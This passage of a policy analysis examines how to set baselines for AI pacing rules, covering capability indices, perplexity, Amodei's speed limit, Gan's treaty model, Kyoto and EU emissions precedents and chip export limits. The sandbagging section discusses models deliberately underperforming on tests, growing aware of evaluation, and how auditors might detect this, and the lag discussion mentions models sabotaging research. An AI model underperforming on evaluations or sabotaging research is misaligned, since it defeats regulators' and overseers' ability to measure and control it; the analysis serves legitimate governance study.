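where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, which lets it compare models that never took the same tests. It then fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. On that scale GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. Epoch put the recent rise in the best score at about 14 points a year.

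METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a model's time horizon. This is based on how long skilled people take to do METR's tasks, most of which involve software. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success on a task to the logarithm of that time, and the horizon is the task length at which the chance is 50%. METR's figures run from a few minutes for GPT-4 to about three and a half hours for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026. In May 2026, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had, so a baseline set at that time for the strongest models would have been only a lower bound.

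### What a 10% reduction could mean

The size of a percentage reduction in ECI score depends on where Epoch sets the scale's zero, which is arbitrary. Cutting GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 by 10% gives 150, the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI released 13 months before Astra. But Epoch could subtract 100 from every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty, and the formula would fit equally well, because it uses only the difference between them. Astra would then score 67, and a 10% reduction would remove 6.7 points, or about six months of progress.

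Minutes do begin at zero, so a 10% reduction in METR's time horizon at least has a definite meaning. But the reduction is very small, because by recent estimates the horizon doubles about every four months, and at that rate 10% is less than three weeks of progress. A regulator might instead take 10% off the logarithm of the horizon, since METR's curve uses logarithms and progress comes in doublings. The result would then depend on the unit of time. A horizon of 16 hours would fall to about 12 hours if the regulator measured it in hours, and to about 8 hours if the regulator measured it in minutes.

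A rule could avoid these problems by limiting differences between scores. It might allow the best ECI score to rise by 7 points a year, half the recent rate, or require companies to stay at the level of a named model for 12 months. Both versions still need a baseline, but neither depends on the scale's zero point. However, a 7-point rise could be far more dangerous near the level at which models can automate AI research than below it.

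Lifland and colleagues give the ECI a smaller role. They would use a capability index to check whether their limits on compute shares were slowing progress enough, perhaps one focused on risky abilities such as automating AI research. Auditors would test internal models as well as released ones. An error in the index would then lead to a poor adjustment of the shares at the next review, but if the index itself set the limit, an error would immediately change what a company may build.

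### Scores that change when the model doesn't

A capability score depends on the measurement method as well as the model. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical modelling, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If a company had been required to make a 10% reduction from an uncorrected baseline, the correction alone could have lowered its score by twice that amount. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals about 40 days of progress. An error of that size would matter little to a rule meant to gain a year, but it would undermine one that required small percentage reductions. In June, METR published three values for a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and warned that its figures were not robust. A regulator would have had to choose one or write a rule for combining them.

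The software around a model can make a larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it under two set-ups on the same day. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model keeps available during a long task. If a regulator took the baseline from the second set-up and ran later tests with the first, the scores would show a 37% reduction even if Astra had not changed. The second score is also so close to the maximum that the test could no longer register improvement.

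Publishing the test version, tools and computing budget with each baseline would prevent the crudest mismatches. A better safeguard is to keep the baseline model and retest it whenever the method changes. If a correction to the method lowers the model's score by 20%, the baseline falls by the same amount. Capability has an advantage over compute here, because a company can rerun its 2025 model if it has kept the weights (the numbers that training produced) and the surrounding software, whereas nobody can go back and meter the chip-hours used in 2025. Legally requiring companies to preserve both the weights and the software would cost very little.

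### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

Pachocki's disclosure in November came with a proposal for another common measure, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better, and perfect prediction would score 0.

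The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later OpenAI model that began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross before reaching a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the limit he proposes.

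A developer can compute perplexity before turning the pretrained model into a product, and it reflects better algorithms, which a count of operations does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a METR commentator, Tenobrus, who doubts that it is exactly right for pacing but prefers it to compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency appear to explain much of the acceleration in AI research.

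However, the scores are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's come from held-out parts of its own codebase, and another lab's code may be easier or harder to predict. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) also objects that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 840. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their scores are 0.84 and 0.70, and only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's window. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would correct for the difference in tokens, and a neutral body could supply a secret text on which to test every company's models.

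Other weaknesses would remain, several of which Pachocki lists. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay at its baseline and still improve its models through later training. The lowest achievable score is also unknown. If it is 0, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 was 16% of the possible reduction, but if it is 0.5, the same drop was 37%. A percentage reduction therefore makes no more sense on this scale than on the ECI. Pachocki's agreed ceiling doesn't require a percentage reduction, but it would need other measurements besides perplexity, as he proposes. No other developer had agreed to the ceiling when he published.

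### Deliberate underperformance

Every capability rule gives someone a reason to influence the score. Once a limit is in force, a company gains from a low score because its model appears to comply. Under Lifland and colleagues' plan, a low score would also let the company avoid a smaller compute share. Evaluators use the term "sandbagging" for deliberate underperformance on a test. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in limits based on estimated risk, because such limits would reward artificially low estimates.

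While the regulator is still setting the baseline, companies have the opposite incentive and want to score high. Suppose a company must stay 10 ECI points below its baseline. If its baseline score is 160, it may build models that score up to 150. If it raises the baseline score to 164 by giving the model more time and better tools during the test, its limit rises to 154. It can gain more room later by testing new models with fewer tools, which lowers their scores. The company can do both without making a false statement, and each test may look reasonable on its own. This is another reason to have an outside body run both tests under identical conditions.

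Companies also advertise high scores to customers and investors, so a model that did much worse in a regulator's test than in its maker's publicity would quickly attract attention. This check doesn't work for models that a company keeps for internal research, and those models matter most to a rule about automated AI development.

Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect sandbagging. They mainly suggest training the model further on AI research tasks and checking whether its performance jumps, since a little extra training should bring out an existing ability. They would also have automated auditors review the company's research for signs that it had trained a model to underperform. Private benchmarks would make it harder to prepare for particular questions.

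If further training produces a sudden jump in a model's score, the first score was almost certainly too low. The absence of a jump is weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability or the auditors may have trained it badly, so a score remains a lower bound on what the model can do. Auditors also need access to the weights and training records, which ordinary outside testers lack. A model may also underperform without the company intending it. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained, and expects current auditing methods to get worse at catching problems. Detection is probably more reliable when a company plans the underperformance, since a plan involves staff and leaves records. Because tests can miss some of a model's capability, a regulator should set the limit some distance below the level that worries it.

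### Amodei's speed limit

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement needs much less precise measurement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes such a limit among five principles for legislation. It would make a developer wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The suggested wait is 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has begun with 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

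Two reference points replace the usual baseline. One is the date a model's training ends, from which Anthropic counts its 14 days. Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. The other is an earlier level of capability. The legal wait would apply to a "significantly more capable" model, as Parekh (2026) paraphrases it in *AI*, and Anthropic's own wait to one that advances the frontier. The rule limits how soon a company may use a capability for research, but leaves the company free to create it.

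Whether a waiting period applies depends on which earlier model a new one is compared with. Suppose "significantly" means 5 ECI points. If the regulator compares each model with the one before it, a company could train three models in a row, each 4 points above the last, and gain 12 points without waiting, which is about ten months of progress at the recent rate. If the regulator instead compares each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, the second model is 8 points ahead and the wait applies. This comparison would have to cover unreleased models, and sandbagging that lowered a score by a single point could determine whether the rule applied.

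The wait is short compared with recent progress. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier moves about half a point in 14 days and 2 to 3.5 points in 60 to 90 days. Lifland and colleagues' nine-month lag would keep research models about 10 points behind. If progress accelerates, each of these delays covers more points, so the rule becomes stricter as recursive improvement takes off. Lifland and colleagues consider this an advantage of their version. People who doubt that a rapid acceleration is coming can accept the rule more easily, since it would have little effect in the world they expect.

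METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, which suggests that there is a real speedup the speed limit could reduce. But a company waiting to use its newest model can still use the previous one, so it loses only the newest model's advantage over the previous one. Enforcement would also depend on separating research into stronger models from permitted safety research, a distinction that Larsen and Dean could not define precisely for compute.

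Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei attributes the delay to security and alignment work, not to any incident. The delay may well be a real sacrifice in a close race, but it is measured from a start date that Anthropic chose. That makes it a reduction from a business-as-usual path, and outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account of that path.

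Safety experts quoted by Common Dreams argued that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Casar repeated his call for a ban. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum for the states and leave liability intact, but finds Anthropic's idea of good practice woefully inadequate.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, thinks Anthropic is trying to burden its competitors. *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece in OhmyNews that shares his suspicion, reports his allegation that Anthropic's lobbyists want the rules to start at 10²⁵ operations. The article puts the training of current frontier models at about 10²⁷. Sacks expects a 10²⁵ threshold to catch startups that only adapt an existing model. If Congress kept the revenue and spending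 tests in Anthropic's published framework, most of those startups would be exempt. His objection also weakens with time, because better algorithms make a run of 10²⁵ operations produce a more capable model. Such a run would match today's 10²⁷ in about four years at e = 3, and in about two and a half years at e = 6.

### When capability stands still but compute grows

A rule that holds back one country's models must also account for rivals abroad. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If only the leader adopts a lag on research models, its own chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%, but the chance that either country causes one rises from 80% to 87%. The lag slows the leader late in the period of acceleration, so the follower can catch up when models are most dangerous. These probabilities are assumed or derived from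 assumptions, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

Gan then asks whether both countries could agree to freeze capability. Each would stop research into stronger models, continue safety research and keep building data centres. The gap in capability would stay constant, but the time available to respond to cheating would shrink, because a secret programme that started later would have more compute and close the gap in less time.

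At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader, and it has less left to learn from the leader as it approaches the leader's level. With compute doubling every six months, the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of compliance and 5.7 months after two years.

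Monitoring has to catch a cheater within that shrinking window. In the example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and an undetected breakout at 3.2, and a country caught cheating ends up in the race. If p is the chance of detection in time, cheating stops paying when

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which requires p to be at least 32%. Discoveries arrive at random at a rate of m a month, so the chance of one within w months is 1 − exp(−m × w). A shorter window therefore needs a higher m, and a higher m costs more. The most that either country will pay is its gain from cooperation, 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. At a cost of 27 for each unit of m, that buys about 0.056 discoveries a month, which is enough only while the window is at least 6.9 months long. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that Gan's countries would no longer pay for enough monitoring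 to keep the pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| Both do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute but stays six months behind | never holds |

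The date is most sensitive to compute growth and monitoring costs. It also depends on the values placed on cooperation and breakout, and Gan concedes that no evidence guides the underlying figures for survival and control. The example also uses lower risks than the rest of the model. With the model's own 75% risk from unrestrained development, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart doesn't deter one. With a 25% risk, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, because the countries gain too little from cooperating to justify the monitoring.

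Another assumption is that the follower wins something decisive by passing the frozen frontier. If only the first country to reach the end of the acceleration wins, a secret advance by the follower isn't decisive in this example, because the leader still finishes first even if it waits out a planned 36-month pause before restarting. Deterrence is also weaker than it may sound, since at the minimum level of monitoring a cheating country still has a 68% chance of not being detected in time.

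All this makes 18.9 months a poor forecast, but the mechanism behind it still holds under most of these changes. Both sides can comply fully with a capability baseline while each side's ability to break out keeps growing. Gan's model holds research productivity fixed while capability is frozen, so algorithmic gains during the pause, for example from published safety research, would shorten the catch-up time further than the model predicts. A treaty could slow this by pairing the capability limit with a limit on new compute. If the follower's effective compute also stopped growing, its catch-up time would stop shrinking, and monitoring that was sufficient at the start would stay sufficient.

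## Choosing the reference period

After choosing a unit, the regulator has to pick the year or years whose data set the baseline. In a mature industry, most years look much alike, so the argument is usually about unusual ones, such as a year with a strike or a mild winter. In AI, a company's compute in 2024 may be a tenth of its compute in 2026, so the age of the data matters more than whether the year was unusual.

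### How quickly a base year goes out of date

Suppose compute grows by a factor g a year and the base year lies n years back. Present use is then gⁿ times the baseline, and a required cut of r leaves a company with

(1 − r) ÷ gⁿ

of what it uses now. With g = 4 and a 30% cut, a base year one year back leaves 17.5% of current use, and a base year two years back leaves 4.4%.

Fourfold annual growth is high but plausible, since Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute grew that fast in the year to mid-2026. Measured rates for the industry are somewhat lower. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the historical growth of American compute at about 3 times a year. Emberson's figure for the world's capacity is 3.3, and You's figure for the computing power of newly sold chips is 2.5. The table shows what a 30% cut leaves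 at each rate.

| Yearly growth | Base year one year back | Two years back | Three years back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 (a mature industry) | 68% | 66% | 64% |
| 2.5 (new chips sold, worldwide) | 28% | 11% | 4.5% |
| 3 (American compute) | 23% | 7.8% | 2.6% |
| 3.3 (world capacity) | 21% | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| 4 (Anthropic's spending) | 17.5% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

The choice among the three years makes little difference in the top row, but in the other rows each extra year changes the result more than the 30% reduction does.

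The baseline keeps aging until the limit takes effect, which may be long after the law passes. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would start after 18 months. If a law with that delay used baseline data that was a year old when it passed, the data would be two and a half years old when the limit began. If compute use grew by a factor of 3.3 each year, a 30% cut from the baseline would then leave 3.5% of the compute in use when the limit began.

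Growth within the base year also makes a cut deeper than its stated percentage. A lab that triples its compute smoothly over the year ends it running at about 1.65 times its average rate. A limit 30% below the year's total would therefore require a cut of about 58% from the lab's year-end rate. A regulator could use the last quarter instead, but a shorter period is noisier, and a company can inflate it more cheaply.

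A regulator can still use an old base year if that year has the best data. It chooses the real cut it wants, R, and sets the limit at (1 − R) × gⁿ times the baseline, where g is the annual growth factor for compute and n is the number of years since the base year. For a real cut of 30% with g = 3.3 and n = 1, the limit is 2.31 times the baseline. This would be hard to defend politically, because a law meant to reduce compute would appear to permit a 131% increase. The regulator also needs an accurate estimate of g. If compute had grown by a factor of 2.5, the same limit would cut use by only 8%, and if it had grown by a factor of 4, by 42%.

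### One year, an average or the highest year

Labs A, B and C used 260, 540 and 90 units in 2026. A 30% cut gives them these limits:

| Reference period | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Total | Real cut from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 140 | 126 | 0 | 266 | 70% |
| 2026 | 182 | 378 | 63 | 623 | 30% |
| Mean of 2024–26 | 131 | 182 | 21 | 334 | 62.5% |

Labs B and C would argue for 2026, with some justification, because only that year's figures reflect the industry as it is. Lab A also gets its highest limit from 2026, but that baseline would give Lab B twice as much compute as Lab A, while 2025 would keep Lab A slightly ahead. If Lab A cares more about its rank than its size, it will support 2025 and point out that the figures are harder to manipulate for a year that ended before anyone drafted the rule. A government that wants a deep cut may also support 2025.

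No lab would make the mean its first choice, and Lab A does worse under it than under either single year. Its most likely supporters are officials who know it from other regimes. Germany averaged each plant's emissions over 2000–02 for the European Union's first carbon market, and the Kigali Amendment on refrigerants also uses three-year windows. Averaging makes sense where use goes up and down, because it stops one unusual year from setting the baseline.

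It works badly when use only goes up. The mean of the last three years, as a fraction of the latest year, is

(1 + 1/g + 1/g²) ÷ 3.

At 3% annual growth, a three-year average is 97% of the latest year's value, so averaging barely lowers a company's baseline. With fourfold annual growth (g = 4), it is 44%. The latest year then supplies about three-quarters of the sum, so the average does little smoothing and mainly scales down the latest year's value.

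To smooth the baseline without that side effect, a regulator can average each lab's share of the industry's compute over the three years and apply it to the latest total. Lab A had 62.5% of the three labs' compute in 2024, 53% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, for an average of 48%. Applied to the 623 units that remain after the intended 30% cut, this gives Lab A 300 units, with 302 for Lab B and 21 for Lab C. Lab A is therefore allowed to expand from 260 units to 300, while Lab C loses more than three-quarters of its compute. Averaging shares corrects the size of the total baseline but creates a dispute over how to divide it among the labs.

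Using the highest of several years as the baseline protects a company whose compute use fell in one of them because of a fire, a failed supplier or a move between data centres. Similarly, in the first phase of the EU's emissions trading scheme, Britain averaged a plant's emissions over 1998–2003 after dropping the lowest year. From 2013, the EU based a plant's free allowances on the higher of its median output in 2005–08 and its median output in 2009–10, after the financial crisis.

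While every lab is growing, each lab's highest year is its latest year, so a highest-year baseline is the same as a latest-year one. The two differ for a lab that has shrunk. Suppose a lab used 300 units in 2025, sold half its chips to a rival, and used 150 in 2026. Its highest-year baseline is 300, so after a 30% cut it may use 210, which is 40% more than it uses now. The rival's highest year is 2026, when it was already running the purchased chips. Both baselines then include the same hardware, and the sum of all the baselines exceeds the industry's use in any year. A highest-year rule therefore has to move the past use of any chips sold from the seller's record to the buyer's.

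### Kyoto and the countries that had shrunk

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol shows the effect of using an old base year when some participants have since grown and others have collapsed. It gave each industrial country an emissions allowance for 2008–12 equal to five times its base-year emissions, multiplied by a percentage negotiated for that country. The base year was normally 1990, which the 1992 climate convention had already used.

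American emissions were about a tenth above their 1990 level by the time of the Kyoto conference. The agreed 7% cut from 1990 therefore meant a cut of about 15% from emissions at the time, before any further growth, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Russia and Ukraine, by contrast, agreed only not to exceed their 1990 levels, and their heavy industry had collapsed with the Soviet economy. By 2000, Russia's emissions had fallen by more than a third and Ukraine's by more than half.

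The protocol also let countries in transition from central planning use other base years. Bulgaria and Poland chose 1988, Romania 1989 and Slovenia 1986, while Hungary used the average of 1985–87. The argument was that much of eastern Europe was already in crisis in 1990, so that year was a poor guide to a normal economy. The choice had a large effect in Poland, where emissions in 1988 were about a fifth higher than in 1990, so a 6% cut still let the country emit more than it had in 1990.

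When the period ended in 2012, countries held unused permits for around 13 billion tonnes, about a quarter of the world's greenhouse gas emissions for a year. Russia and Ukraine held most of them. Critics called the surplus "hot air" because it came from the economic collapse, and any country that bought these permits could emit more without anyone else emitting less.

Most of the fall in emissions had happened before the negotiators met, so the surplus was not a forecasting mistake. A base year of 1995 would have removed much of the surplus, but also much of Russia's reason to join, and the treaty could not enter into force without Russia once the United States had withdrawn. The generous base year was partly a concession to secure participation. Critics who count only the surplus overlook this, though a government that makes such a concession would do better to state it openly than to hide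 it in a base year.

Later negotiators partly fixed the problem by adding a more recent reference period. The Doha Amendment of 2012 required any part of a country's new yearly allocation that exceeded its average emissions in 2008–10 to be cancelled. An AI regulator could apply a similar rule from the beginning by setting each lab's baseline at its level in an old year or a recent one, whichever is lower. Compared with using the old year alone, this would not change the baselines of Labs A, B and C, whose old-year levels would always be lower, but it would reduce the baseline of the lab that had sold half its chips.

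### Forecasts and Europe's first carbon market

A projected path avoids the problem of old data because it is based on an estimate of what a company would have used in the year the limit applies. If Lab B would have tripled its use again, its business-as-usual figure for 2027 is 1,620, and a 30% cut allows it 1,134, more than twice its 2026 use. This kind of baseline slows growth without reducing use, which may be what a government wants from pacing. But the result depends on a figure that nobody can observe, because once the rule applies, the company's use in 2027 is no longer unrestricted.

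The European Union's emissions trading system relied heavily on forecasts when it began in 2005. Governments had to divide free allowances among more than 10,000 plants, and most governments had no verified record of what each plant emitted. They used figures that the companies supplied at short notice, then added forecasts of how much each sector would grow.

In spring 2006, governments published the first verified emissions. For 2005, plants had received allowances for about 2.1 billion tonnes but emitted about 2.0 billion, a surplus of about 80 million tonnes, or 4%. The price of an allowance, which had reached about €30 in April, fell by more than half within about two weeks. By the end of 2007 it was close to zero, because companies couldn't carry surplus allowances over into the next period.

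Economists still had to work out how much of the surplus was over-allocation. Suppose plants receive 100 allowances and emit 97 tonnes, leaving a surplus of 3. If they would have emitted 97 tonnes without the scheme, the forecast was too high and the scheme did not reduce emissions. If they would have emitted 105, the limit was below business as usual, and the plants cut 8 tonnes because allowances had a price. Ellerman and Buchner, in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (2008), found that emissions were about 3% below allocations over 2005 and 2006 and argued that the gap reflected both over-allocation and abatement.

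In *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (2011), Anderson and Di Maria tried to separate over-allocation from real cuts in emissions. They used earlier industrial emissions to estimate what each country would have emitted without the scheme, then compared this with its allocation and its verified emissions. Over the three years, they found over-allocation of about 280 million allowances and real cuts of about 247 million tonnes. They also found about 73 million tonnes of extra emissions, possibly from companies that expected high emissions to earn them more allowances later. The scheme therefore probably did reduce emissions, even though its baseline was too generous. However, the estimate depends on the accuracy of a statistical model that is itself another business-as-usual projection.

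For 2008–12, the European Commission started from verified 2005 emissions and cut the governments' proposed totals by about a tenth. This fixed the bad data, but the Commission could not foresee the recession of 2008–09, which, together with imported credits, left a surplus of about 2 billion allowances by 2013.

Forecasts of AI compute would have far larger errors. A misjudgement of a few percent was enough to ruin the European price, while compute that grows 2.5 times a year and compute that grows 3.3 times a year differ by 32% after one year and by 74% after two. Suppose a regulator projects annual growth of 3.3 times and orders a 30% cut from that path, but unrestricted growth would have been 2.5 times. The limit cuts the companies' use by 8% in the first year. In the second year, the limit is 0.7 × 3.3² = 7.6 times the starting level, but the companies would have used only 6.25 times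 that level, so from then on they can comply without changing anything. A forecast that the regulator revises every six months would do less harm, but each revision would reopen the argument about the baseline.

### References that move with the calendar

A rolling baseline uses the latest completed period each time, so its data stay current. If each year's limit is 30% below the previous year's use, Lab B may use 378 in 2027, 265 in 2028 and 185 in 2029. The reductions compound, so a law described as a 30% cut amounts to a 66% cut after three years. A regulator who wants a single 30% cut has to specify that the baseline stops rolling once companies have made it.

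A rolling average can turn an apparent freeze into a permanent cut. Suppose a rule only forbids a lab to exceed its average compute over the previous three years. Lab B's average for 2024–26 is 260, so the rule halves its compute at once. If Lab B then uses its full limit each year, the limit rises to 327, then 376, then falls back and eventually settles at 340, which is 37% below the lab's 2026 compute.

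A growth limit, such as the SAFE AI Act might allow, has to specify whether growth counts from last year's limit or last year's use. If the permitted growth is 50% and Lab B uses only 600 of its 2027 limit of 810, a rule based on limits allows it 1,215 in 2028, and a rule based on use allows it 900. Under the rule based on use, using less in one year lowers the lab's limit in every later year, so the lab has good reason to run its chips just to preserve its future limits. Counting from the limit avoids this but lets unused allowance accumulate.

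Lifland and colleagues' proposal to keep the newest models out of AI research also uses a rolling reference, applied to models. Companies could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. In October, a company could use models from January or before, and in November it could also use those from February. The regulator would need a training date for each model and auditors who can tell whether work counts as AI research, but would not have to reconstruct past compute. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to do this with some practice. They would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exceptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

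They also consider a fixed reference, under which no model above a set capability could do AI research. They think this is feasible for a single country only if the level is fairly high, presumably because a fixed level becomes stricter relative to foreign competitors each month, while a nine-month lag stays the same. The rolling reference also keeps humans in more control for a while, because it delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Companies could sell a model before using it for their own research, so the public would probably get new capabilities before the companies' researchers could use them.

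How much the lag slows progress depends on how much of the research AI does. In the extreme case, AI does all of it, and capability grows at a rate proportional to the capability of the models at work. If k is the growth rate without a lag and L is the lag, the growth rate with the lag, λ, satisfies

λ = k × exp(−λ × L).

With a nine-month lag, a capability measure that would otherwise double every two years takes two and a half years to double, one that would double every four months takes 8.4 months, and one that would double every month takes 4.3 months. The reference slows down along with the models it limits, because each nine-month-old model also came from older models. Human researchers and additional compute would make the real effect smaller, but the pattern agrees with more detailed modelling by Lifland and colleagues, in which the lag permits faster progress than their compute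 floors at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels.

The weak point is the training date, which is hard to define because developers keep improving a model after pretraining, sometimes for months. If the nine months run from the end of pretraining, a company can finish that stage early and add most of the capability afterwards. If they run from the last change to the weights, every small fix restarts the period. A workable rule would probably restart it only when retesting showed a significant gain in capability, which brings back the problems of measuring capability.

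### Fixed quantities in the 2025 diffusion rule

American export controls already contain reference quantities for compute, but the controls limit where chips go, not how much compute anyone uses in total. The most elaborate ones were in the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none, and most of the world fell in between.

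Each country in the middle tier could import chips equivalent to 49,901 H100s through 2027. The limit covered the whole period, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028. Orders of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents didn't count toward it. A company from such a country could get a separate, larger limit by meeting strict security conditions. The company's year-end limit was about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, rising to 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027.

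None of these figures came from a country's own past, so no government could complain about the choice of year or gain from a favourable one. The drawback is that very different countries got the same number, with Singapore, India and Switzerland in the same tier as Yemen. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose most, because its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027.

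CSIS also argues that the limits would shrink as chips improved. The 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, 13,000 of its GB300s, or 6,500 of the chips expected in 2027. This is slightly misleading, because a smaller number of better chips does the same work. The country's capacity would have shrunk only relative to everyone else's. With world capacity growing 3.3 times a year, a fixed quantity falls to 9% of its original share in two years. The company schedule had a milder version of the same problem. A company that began with 100,000 at the end of 2025 would have needed about 1.09 million two years later to keep its share, but the schedule allowed 320,000.

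The rule required American companies to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and at least 75% in the top tier, with no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. According to industry data that CSIS cites, more than half of AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and more than 75% in the top tier. The required shares therefore came close to freezing the existing distribution, which served as a baseline even though the rule named no base year. Individual companies could still be far from the average. Oracle, for instance, had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7% limit.

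There is no record of how well any of this would have worked. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the country tiers among the parts removed. The new rule has no historical reference. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China or another restricted country more than a fixed amount of compute, equal to roughly 760 H100s.

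### Limits tied to someone else's purchases

A baseline can also depend on what another party does. The clearest example in AI is *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that took effect on 15 January. It ended the near-automatic refusal of licences to sell Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, to China. One condition is that, for each chip model, the total computing power exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count runs from the chip's first American shipment to the date of the licence application.

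The reference is thus a running total. It can't fall, and a seller who applies later may have a larger limit, but it rises only as long as Americans keep buying that particular chip. By early 2026 they had mostly stopped. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s and that American customers had bought about 85% of them. The limit is then

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 chips.

Including AMD's eligible chip, the MI325X, brings the limit to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. If the government also licensed the older chips that meet the rule's technical criteria, the limit would be 2.3 million. The 85% figure is based on where large AI computers in general are located, not on H200 sales, and each percentage point of error changes the Nvidia limit by 10,000 chips. An H200 performs about as many operations as an H100, so 890,000 of them would increase China's current stock, as estimated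 by ChinaTalk, by almost a third.

Because American buyers have moved to newer chips, this limit no longer grows with total American compute. CNAS points out that if American compute keeps tripling each year while exports stay fixed, the American lead will widen. Representative Moolenaar's suggested limit, 10% of total American capacity, would grow with that capacity, rising ninefold in two years at the same rate.

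The exporter supplies the US sales figures that determine its own limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will routinely check such certifications, but the independent laboratory required by the rule tests only the chips' performance, not the sales figures. CNAS regards the limit as more a statement of policy than a hard constraint, because the administration can change the rule or approve exports above the limit at any time.

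In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the department had approved more than 879,000. These approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover the H200 and the MI325X, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The total is very close to the 890,000 that CNAS had estimated in January, which would be consistent with the department stopping approvals when it reached the limit. But the estimate is rough, so the match could be a coincidence.

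Companies had received none of the approved chips by May and very few by July. Around 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to late October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported. The Commerce Department still cites the January rule as the basis for its licensing, so the 50% limit appears to remain in force. Because Chinese policy and Nvidia's own decision have held back deliveries so far, the limit has been little tested as a restraint on trade.

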